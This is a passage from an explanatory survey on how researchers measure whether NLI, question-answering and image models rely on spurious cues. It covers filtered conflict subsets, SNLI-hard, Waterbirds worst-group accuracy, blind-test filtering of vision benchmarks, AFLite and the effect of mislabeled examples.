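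Model F follows the cue on one question in five and answers 90% of the others correctly. The conflict questions are no harder for it than the rest. By the formula from the first section, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% on the aligned questions and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% on the conflict questions. Both models score 90% overall, and no combination of these accuracies distinguishes them.

Conflict examples are likely to be harder. For example, a true caption that contains "nobody" usually describes an absence, which is harder to infer than the presence of a dog in a field. Wrong labels are also more common in rare groups, and they lower the score on conflict examples further.

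If the task has three or more possible answers, the errors can help distinguish the two models. Model F's extra errors would all be the answer that the cue points to, whereas Model E's errors should be spread over the wrong answers. This check doesn't work in a two-choice task, because there is only one wrong answer. The alternative is to find out how hard the conflict examples are without the cue, by giving them to people or by training a second model that has less reason to use the cue.

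### People as a control in question answering

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) examines a cue that people identified in SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of words from a given passage. The answer is often close to words that also appear in the question, so a model can search for those words and pick a phrase nearby. To measure reliance on this cue, a program counts the words between each right answer and the nearest question word, then uses a threshold to split the validation set (another part of the data kept out of training) into questions with near answers and questions with far answers. The far group is the conflict subset.

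Their score is more cautious than a plain gap. They use bootstrapping, drawing 800 questions from each group 100 times and computing the model's accuracy each time, to get a range of accuracies for each group. The score is the distance in percentage points from the bottom of the better group's range to the top of the worse group's, leaving out the most extreme 2.5% at those two ends. If the ranges overlap, the score is zero. However, they also choose the threshold that maximizes this distance, which raises the score again.

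Mikula and colleagues did this for seven cues. SQuAD's validation set has three people's answers to each question, so they could compute the same score for people by comparing the annotators with one another and keeping the smallest result.

| What divides the questions | BERT | RoBERTa-Large | Flan-T5-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to a question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
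| Similarity of wording between question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage of the type asked for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Number of words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence of the passage that holds the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BERT's largest difference is for answer length, but people show a slightly larger one (last column), probably because it is harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. BERT's second-largest difference is for distance to a question word. BERT does much worse when the answer is far away and people hardly do worse, so of the two differences, only this one is good evidence that BERT relies on the cue. Flan-T5, which had trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, comes close to people on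 most of the cues.

Human scores are an imperfect control, since a question can be easy for people and hard for a model for reasons unrelated to any cue. For example, long sentences between the question word and the answer might make a question hard for a model but not for people.

A smaller score is not always an improvement, either. Mikula and colleagues tried to reduce BERT's reliance on answer length with LearnedMixin, a variant of the product of experts described earlier. The score fell from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the human level. Accuracy on the worse group rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%, so the score fell almost entirely because accuracy on the better group dropped by about 10 points. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the worse group's accuracy alongside the score.

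### Why better scores elsewhere don't show less reliance

Many researchers judge such remedies by testing the model on another dataset for the same task. If the model does better there, they conclude that it relies less on the cues of its training data. Mikula and colleagues checked this for three methods, applying each to one cue at a time:

| Training method | Distance score, average over six cues | Change on three other datasets |
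|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.7 | – |
| Repeating examples from the rarer group | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | −5.3 |
| Lowering the model's confidence where the cue works | 4.6 | +2.3 |

The method that reduced the distance most did worst on the other datasets, and the one that did best on them barely changed the distance. When the researchers used the third method, confidence regularization, against the distance cue, the model gained 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions, but its score for that cue worsened from 8.6 to 9.7.

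Question-answering datasets probably share cues, so a model can learn to rely on a SQuAD cue without training on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on other datasets and used SQuAD's validation questions to measure how much it relied on each cue. For the distance cue, which is how close an answer is to the question's words, the model scored 3.6 after training on NaturalQuestions and 5.2 after training on TriviaQA, compared with 4.8 after training on SQuAD and 0.3 for people. A model that picks answers near the question's words will often be right on those datasets too. The exception was AdversarialQA, a set of questions collected to fool a SQuAD model. After training on it, the model scored 1.7.

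So a score on a new dataset can't replace measuring the cue, for much the same reason that MultiNLI's mismatched test set didn't expose the hypothesis-only classifier.

### Worst-group accuracy for images

For images, the usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, which Sagawa and colleagues used on the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The worst group is normally a conflict group, such as water birds on land.

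The other standard dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the cue is gender. Only about 1% of the training faces are blond men, according to *FairDropout* (2025), so a model can do well by rarely calling a man blond. CelebA's groups are purely filtered subsets, because annotators had labeled real photographs for both attributes. Waterbirds is partly hand-built, because its makers pasted the pictures together.

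*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives results for all four groups in Waterbirds. The last column shows results for the same model after it was trained on images from each group equally often.

| Group | Training images | Standard training | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
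| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 91.9% |

This comparison controls for difficulty because both columns use the same test images. The model did 36 points worse on water birds when they were on land with standard training, but only 6 points worse with training on equal groups. If water birds on land were simply hard to recognise, changing the mix of training images should not have helped so much. However, the figures come from a single training run.

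The control can't separate reliance on the background from too little training on pictures of water birds on land. The training set had only 56 of them. When the groups were sampled equally, the model saw each one about 60 times as often as each picture of a land bird on land. It may have learned to ignore the background, or it may just have learned more about this kind of picture.

There is evidence that models memorise such images as exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports models that were perfect on the rare groups in the training data but poor on the same groups in the test data. Kumar found that blurring training images changed the model's answer for about 70% of those in the two rare groups, but only 3% to 7% of those in the two common groups. A model that memorises the exceptions could keep using the background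 to classify everything else, including new water birds on land.

Water birds also make up less than a quarter of the training images, so a model has a reason to guess "land bird" that is unrelated to backgrounds. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which balancing the two classes removed most of the difficulty of both Waterbirds and CelebA. The Spawrious dataset contains generated images of four dog breeds, with equal numbers of each breed and different backgrounds in training and testing. None of the methods tested with a standard image model reached 70% accuracy on its hardest version.

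The clearest evidence that models rely on the background in Waterbirds comes from removing the rare groups, in which bird and background don't match, from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) did this with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' training method, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently finds hardest. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, far below chance, so the model was mostly choosing the bird that matched the background. Group DRO can correct for a cue only if the training data contain examples on which the cue fails.

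Recent methods do well without background labels in the training data. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, sorted the training images into clusters of similar pictures and used an image generator to produce more of the rare kinds. They reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. But such results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), standard training alone gave from 20% to 84% across the settings tested on the two datasets.

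### Letting a captioning model find the attributes

Worst-group accuracy requires a label for the cue on every test image, and most image datasets don't have these labels. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) uses a captioning model to generate them. Its method, FewSTAB, tests classifiers that learn each new class from one or five images.

The captioning model describes every image in the test data, and a program keeps the nouns and adjectives as that image's attributes. For example, the caption "a green vase sitting on top of a wooden table" gives "green", "table" and "wooden". For each of five classes, the program then picks an attribute that only some of the images have, such as "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. It trains the classifier on blue vases and green bowls, and tests it on vases that are not blue and preferably green. Among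 the suitable test images, it chooses those with the fewest other common attributes, because those could also act as cues.

Zheng and colleagues compared ten learning methods on these tasks and on tasks with randomly chosen images. They measured accuracy on the worst of the five classes in each task. When the methods had five images per class to learn from in the miniImageNet dataset, FewSTAB lowered this accuracy by 15 points on average.

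Some of that drop must come from the test images being less like the training images, whatever the classifier relies on. In one of their comparisons, the drop was 5 points when the test vases merely lacked the vases' own attribute, and 13 points when they also carried an attribute of another class. Unfamiliarity alone might explain the 5-point drop, but the extra 8 points suggest that the misleading attribute made the classifiers more likely to choose the wrong class.

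The captions are unreliable. On a dataset of bird photographs, two captioning models agreed on only 59% to 70% of the attributes, depending on which model served as the reference. The ranking of the ten methods still stayed almost the same when Zheng and colleagues switched captioning models, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 (1 means identical order). But the FewSTAB rankings also had correlations of 0.90 or more with the rankings on random tasks, so much of the order probably reflects how good the classifiers are in general. FewSTAB is better for showing that these classifiers rely on cues than for deciding which of them relies on cues least.

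### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies and found that benchmarks often disagree on which training methods are best. This suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure how well a method prevents reliance on spurious cues. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

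Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Models trained in the standard way must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. The benchmark must also agree most with other benchmarks that measure something similar. To define "similar", they needed to measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty is due to the cue.

Their number, *K*, works like the last column of Kumar's table. They train one model in the standard way and another with *reweighting*, which gives examples from small groups more weight. Then they compare how much probability the two models give to the right answers on the worst group in the test set:

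K = log( probability under the reweighted model / probability under the standard model )

If *K* is high, the same examples became much easier once the model had less reason to use the cue. If *K* is near zero or negative, reweighting didn't help, and the group is probably hard for some other reason. As a check, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and recomputed *K*. *K* rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background and fell when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

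*K* was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. This plausibly explains the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++. A method can prevent reliance on backgrounds without helping groups that are hard for other reasons, and worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two problems. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Its groups had nearly the same accuracy under standard training, so there was no real worst group to improve.

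MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, is harder to interpret. Going by the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), about 76% of training pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, so the cue is strong. BERT also does much worse on some groups than on others. Yet *K* was −0.15, which suggests that the cue isn't what makes the worst group hard. Bell and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for this purpose. But in the same comparison Group DRO reached 75.6% on the worst group, well above the 65.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had measured for BERT with standard training. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they leave open the possibility that BERT does rely on the cue and that *K* is low because reweighting failed to stop it.

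Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a training method by computing *K* for the new dataset and taking the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. They tested this on eight datasets. On six, the chosen method beat the one with the best average over all benchmarks, by at most 2.2 points. It did worse on the other two, including by 3.6 points on the image dataset MetaShift.

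## Subsets filtered by models that see only part of the input

Word lists, answer distances and background labels all require someone to name the cue first. A *partial-input model* can find cues without that help. It is a classifier that sees only a part of the input that should not be enough to answer the question, so any accuracy above chance must come from patterns in that part.

Gururangan and colleagues used one to split the test sets of SNLI and MultiNLI:

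1. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses and labels of the training set. It never saw a premise.
2. They ran it on the test hypotheses. This is the classifier from the first section, which was right on 67% of SNLI and just over half of MultiNLI.
3. They put the pairs that it got right into an "easy" subset and the rest into a "hard" subset.
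4. They trained ordinary NLI models on both sentences of each pair and scored them on the two subsets.

FastText is the *filter model* because its errors determine which examples stay in the hard subset. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that SNLI-hard has about 3,200 of the 9,824 test pairs, about ten times the 333 conflict pairs that Ross and colleagues found using word counts. For MultiNLI, *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) reports 2,000 test pairs per genre, or 10,000 in each part, so fastText's error rates imply about 4,600 hard pairs in the matched part and 4,800 in the mismatched one.

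Three of the best NLI models of the time did much worse on the hard pairs:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The hard scores on the mismatched part were within half a point of those on the matched part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The scores are still far above what complete reliance would produce, since a model that answered exactly as fastText does would get every hard pair wrong.

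### What the hard subset contains

FastText can get a pair wrong either because the hypothesis's wording points to the wrong label or because the wording gives no hint and it guesses wrong. Suppose the wording revealed the label in half of SNLI's hypotheses and gave no hint in the other half. The classifier would be right on all of the first half and a third of the second, which comes to 67%, its actual score. The hard subset would then contain no misleading cues.

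The truth is probably a mixture, so SNLI-hard is a diluted conflict subset. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, made a purer one by going back to named cues. They collected phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses and go with one label more than 80% of the time. "Dog" followed by any one word and "sleeping", for example, goes with contradiction 97.5% of the time. Their conflict subset for SNLI has the 327 test pairs in which every such phrase points to a wrong label, and their aligned subset has the 1,760 pairs in which every phrase points to the right one. (*HypoNLI* prints the two sizes in the opposite order, but the group's other study lists the matching MultiNLI conflict subset at the smaller size.)

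| Model trained on SNLI | All | Aligned phrases | SNLI-hard | Conflicting phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 97.2% | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 98.2% | 80.3% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 98.9% | 82.7% | 75.8% |

All three models do 7 to 10 points worse on the conflicting phrases than on SNLI-hard, which is expected if SNLI-hard also includes many pairs without a misleading cue. But wrong labels could lower both scores. Liu, Zheng and colleagues give one conflict example in which the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the label is entailment. A bare-chested man is shirtless but may have chest hair, so "neutral" is arguably the correct label, and a model that predicts it is marked wrong.

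Changing the training data helps to separate a model's reliance on spurious features from the difficulty of the examples, as it did for Waterbirds. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to write new SNLI-style pairs, then removed the original and new pairs containing the features with the strongest link to a label, as measured by the *z*-statistic. Training BERT on the remaining pairs raised its score on SNLI-hard from 80.3% to 82.8%, well beyond the variation of about half a point between runs. Its score on the whole test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%.

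Since SNLI-hard is about a third of the test set, these figures imply that BERT's accuracy on the easy pairs fell from about 95% to 91%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 8, mostly because BERT now missed easy pairs that the cues had helped it classify, so it had relied on those cues to some extent. The remaining 8 points could be due to difficulty, wrong labels or cues that the cleaning missed. The comparison is also imperfect because the new training set was much larger (928,000 pairs instead of 549,000).

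### A different filter leaves a different subset

A stronger filter model classifies more pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, so it leaves fewer hard pairs. FastText leaves about 48% of MultiNLI's mismatched pairs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa this way and reached 60.4% accuracy on the mismatched development set, which would leave about 40%. Hard subsets also come from different data. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports results on hard subsets of MultiNLI's validation pairs, because access to the test scores was limited. Scores on "MultiNLI-hard" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same subset.

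The method also works on model-generated data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's NLI pairs correctly without the premises, compared with 72% of SNLI's pairs. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently. Removing the pairs that BERT labeled correctly would leave 12% of GPT-4's pairs.

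Filtering can also create new cues. If a filter removes every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign of entailment or neutral among the remaining examples. Gururangan and colleagues raised this objection to training only on hard examples. The problem matters less for testing, because a model trained on the ordinary data could not have learned the reversed cue. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that easy pairs include real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", so filtering removes part of the task along with some of the cues.

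### Cues that only appear in the full input

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect whether all the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, so SNLI-hard does not target the overlap cue in HANS. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) uses two artificial versions of SNLI to show that partial-input models miss cues that depend on the full input.

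In one, they copied each example three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model sees three identical inputs with three different answers, so it cannot beat chance. A model that sees both sentences can simply read off the answer. A premise-only model would expose this trick, so the other version hides the label from both partial-input models. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label:

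| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together always determine it. A model can therefore get a perfect score without using the meaning of the sentences.

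Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one more word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points are 15% of the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. (These were the "hard" pairs of their own BERT filter, not those of Gururangan and colleagues.)

One of the newly solved pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". People would not call that a contradiction, but in the training data children near cameras tend to be smiling, and BERT had seen similar pairs labeled as contradictions. Another solved pair combines the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys" with the word "train", from a premise about a boy playing with his toy train. That noun is weak but relevant evidence, so some of the 15% may reflect partial understanding. Even so, a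 good score on SNLI-hard shows at most that a model does not depend on cues in the hypothesis alone.

### Cues that a model could use but does not

A partial-input model's accuracy can also overstate how much a full-input model relies on spurious correlations. If a hypothesis-only model scores 70% on SNLI, a model given both sentences could get most of its answers from the hypothesis alone, but it might also use the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests this possibility by editing premises.

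One small challenge set was built from the easy subset of SNLI, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly. These pairs are the most likely to contain cues. Each premise was rewritten so that a different label became correct, while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one pair had a premise about a girl walking an ox in a lush green field and the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", a contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. The cues in the hypothesis now point to the wrong label.

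Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 pairs for each change of label. A RoBERTa model with ordinary SNLI training, which saw both sentences, scored as follows:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would get nearly all of these pairs wrong, and a word-based classifier that saw both sentences scored 16%. Not all of RoBERTa's errors show reliance on spurious correlations, because the labels are sometimes debatable. One author edited the pairs and another labeled them without seeing the intended answer. Their kappa was 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs.

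Accuracy was only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or other detail, and RoBERTa may have kept treating that detail as unsupported even when the new premise supported it. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the difference from the other five groups is too large to be due to chance.

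They also edited 300 examples from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely and the model has to decide which. RoBERTa scored about 75% there, with chance at 50%. They conclude that a successful partial-input model is a warning that other models *might* ignore the rest of the input. Finding out whether a particular model does so requires testing that model, for instance with edited premises or on a hard subset.

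### Blind filters for image benchmarks

Tests with images have the same weakness, because a model may answer a question about a picture without using it. The usual check is a *blind test*, which gives the model the question and any answer options but not the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks filtered with blind tests. MMStar excludes candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and its final questions were then chosen by hand. MMMU-Pro started from MMMU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, and its first filter removed the questions that text-only language models could answer.

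FastText had learned from SNLI's training set, while the language models in these filters answered from what they already knew. A blind test with such a model therefore finds questions that can be answered from general knowledge, such as "How tall is the refrigerator?", but it can miss patterns peculiar to the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, another test of visual skills, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. A model has no basis for predicting these patterns beforehand, but it can learn them from the benchmarks.

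A model can learn to exploit patterns in a test's text without seeing the test itself. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Text alone was therefore enough for nearly as large an improvement, though by Srikanth and Rudinger's argument, this doesn't prove that the model ignored the video when it was available.

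### Training on the test set to find its cues

Many image benchmarks have no training set on which to train a filter model like fastText. The *Test-set Stress-Test* of Brown and colleagues uses the test questions instead. It splits them at random into five equal parts, called folds. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, options and right answers of four folds, then answers the fifth without images. After five rounds, each with a fresh copy of the model, every question has an answer from a copy that never trained on it.

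Each question *x* then gets a score *s(x)*. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit for near misses. A question with a high score can probably be answered without the image. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

A question can score highly because the model knew the answer all along or because it learned a pattern from the other four folds. To separate these, Brown and colleagues also score the model before this training (its *zero-shot* score) and subtract:

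Δs(x) = s(x) − s_zero-shot(x)

The averages for five benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use template-generated questions, have by far the most learnable patterns. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to its score on MMStar, so the two would have looked about equally safe in an ordinary blind test. Training then raised its score by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

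On MMMU, by contrast, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the questions, yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the image. Blind scores also rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench. Both results suggest that models answer MMMU's questions from knowledge. Such questions are a poor test of vision, but a model that answers them is not necessarily following a spurious correlation.

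The exact differences depend on the set-up. On MMMU, counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities changes the difference from −0.7 to +5.4. On CV-Bench, the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points depending on the run and the split into folds. Random folds can put questions about the same scene in both the training and test sets, so the model might learn about that scene rather than a general pattern. Brown and colleagues repeated the VSI-Bench test with all questions about a scene in the same fold, and the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

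They also built a version with a random forest, a simple statistical model that uses features people write for each type of question. This version is less general but easier to interpret. When it predicted the sizes of objects in VSI-Bench, nearly all its success came from the average size of each kind of object. The longest side of the dishwashers, for example, averages 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can usually estimate a dishwasher's size closely without the video.

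The test measures how well a benchmark's questions can be answered from text alone, which doesn't show whether any particular model answers them that way. The text-only model also learns from correct answers that the models under evaluation never see. Brown and colleagues intend the test for benchmark makers, who can rewrite or remove the questions it flags, or vary the answers, before release.

### Removing the questions that need no image

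To remove questions, Brown and colleagues propose *Iterative Bias Pruning*, which adapts an earlier method called AFLite. A program scores all the questions, removes a batch of the highest-scoring ones, and scores the rest again. It stops when it has removed a set number or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Rescoring is necessary because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, removing contradictions that contain "no" changes how the word correlates with the labels.

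They made their published subset, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question, not with this program. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

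A lower blind score is hardly surprising when the filters target questions that a blind model can answer. A better measure of success is the score with video minus the blind score, compared with what happens when the same number of questions disappears at random. For the fine-tuned model, the results were:

| Questions kept | Number | Score with video minus blind score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,130 | 12.4 |
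| Random selection, average of ten | 2,362 | 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning, same share removed from each type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| Iterative pruning, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters increased the difference by 4.3 points, while random removal left it unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For Cambrian-S, a video model made for spatial reasoning, the difference rose from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random removal. For five other models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. The two models with large increases also had the highest blind scores before filtering, so those scores could fall the most when the easily guessed questions were removed.

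The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The easy direction questions grew from 4% to 9% of the benchmark, and the medium ones shrank from 7% to 2%. A model's score on VSI-Bench-Debiased is therefore not directly comparable with its score on VSI-Bench, and Brown and colleagues released the subset as a separate test.

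The larger difference between the scores with and without video seems to come mostly from which questions the filters selected within each type, not from the new mix of types. Iterative pruning gave 14.1 when it removed the same share of every type and about 14.6 when it matched the hand-written filters' mix, so the mix accounts for perhaps half a point.

Pruning had no clear effect on MMMU, where the text-only model had found little to learn. When Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the highest Δs(x) from a set of 900, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's difference rose from 6.7 to 7.5, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 given by a thousand random removals. This is expected if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but it is a weak check, because the same model's difference barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

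The choice of filter model matters even more here than it did for NLI. When the language model and the random forest each picked 200 VSI-Bench questions to remove, only about 19 questions were on both lists, compared with about eight expected by chance. The lists may differ partly because the language model ranked questions by Δs(x) and the forest by s(x). Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, also changed the ranking considerably (rank correlation 0.58).

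Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so the removals may have left new, undetected patterns in its answers. The limit Feng and colleagues described for NLI also applies to every blind filter. For example, a model that sees only the question would never find the background cue in Waterbirds.

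## Subsets filtered by the errors of full models

A filter model that takes the whole input can pick up cues that a blind model misses. Its correct answers may come from a cue or from doing the task properly, and the examples it gets wrong may be misleading, hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

### AFLite

AFLite, the method that Brown and colleagues adapted for image benchmarks, removes examples that simple classifiers can predict. Its inventors applied it to whole datasets before splitting them into training and test parts. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, changed it so that it filters evaluation data separately. For MultiNLI, their version works like this:

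1. Train the filter model on 10% of the training examples. Then use it to turn each training and evaluation example into an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the example inside the model.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on the embeddings, each with a different random selection of 50,000 training examples.
3. Have all 64 classifiers label every evaluation example. Remove the example if at least 48 of them (75%) are right.
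4. Remove up to 10,000 of the most predictable training examples by the same 75% rule, and go back to step 2. Stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training examples.

The classifiers never train on the evaluation examples. The first round alone usually removed more than half of the evaluation set. Since the embeddings come from a model that takes both sentences as input, the classifiers can use valid information about the pair as well as any spurious cues the model learned. The remaining examples are roughly those that the filter model misclassifies.

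Phang and colleagues used 18 language models as filters on four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They then trained all 18 models in the usual way and tested each on every filtered subset.

Stronger filter models generally left harder subsets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set. On the subset filtered with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. Scores on the two multiple-choice datasets fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

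The exception was the weakest models, whose scores on three of the datasets rose slightly as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may follow heuristics like the ones in HANS. AFLite keeps the examples that contradict these heuristics when the filter model is weak and gets them wrong, and other weak models fail on them too. It removes them when the filter model is strong enough to get them right. If this is correct, AFLite keeps conflict examples only for cues that mislead the filter model, so a stronger filter model can make the subset worse at exposing a common cue.

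### Disputed and mislabeled examples

Five crowd workers had labeled each validation example in MultiNLI, and at least three had to agree on a label. Phang and colleagues used these labels to see how much people disagreed about the examples that AFLite kept:

| Filter model | Its accuracy on all of MultiNLI | Agreement on examples removed in the first round | Agreement on examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
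| None | – | – | 88.5% |
| MiniBERTa (weakest) | 60.2% | 90.4% | 87.2% |
| BERT-Base | 82.7% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| DeBERTa (strongest) | 90.8% | 90.6% | 73.2% |

With the strongest filter, fewer than four in five workers, on average, agreed on the label of a remaining example. Agreement could not fall below 60%, because at least three of the five workers had to agree. On SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, but any of these would lower scores even without a spurious cue.

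A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 test examples have the wrong label. Models G and H both give the true answer to all 40, which the scoring counts as errors. Each model also makes 60 real mistakes on the other 960 examples, independently of the other model, so both score 90%. Now keep only the 100 examples that Model G got "wrong":

| Examples | In the full test | Among Model G's errors | Of those, Model H scores as correct |
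|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Correctly labeled | 960 | 60 | about 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | about 56 |

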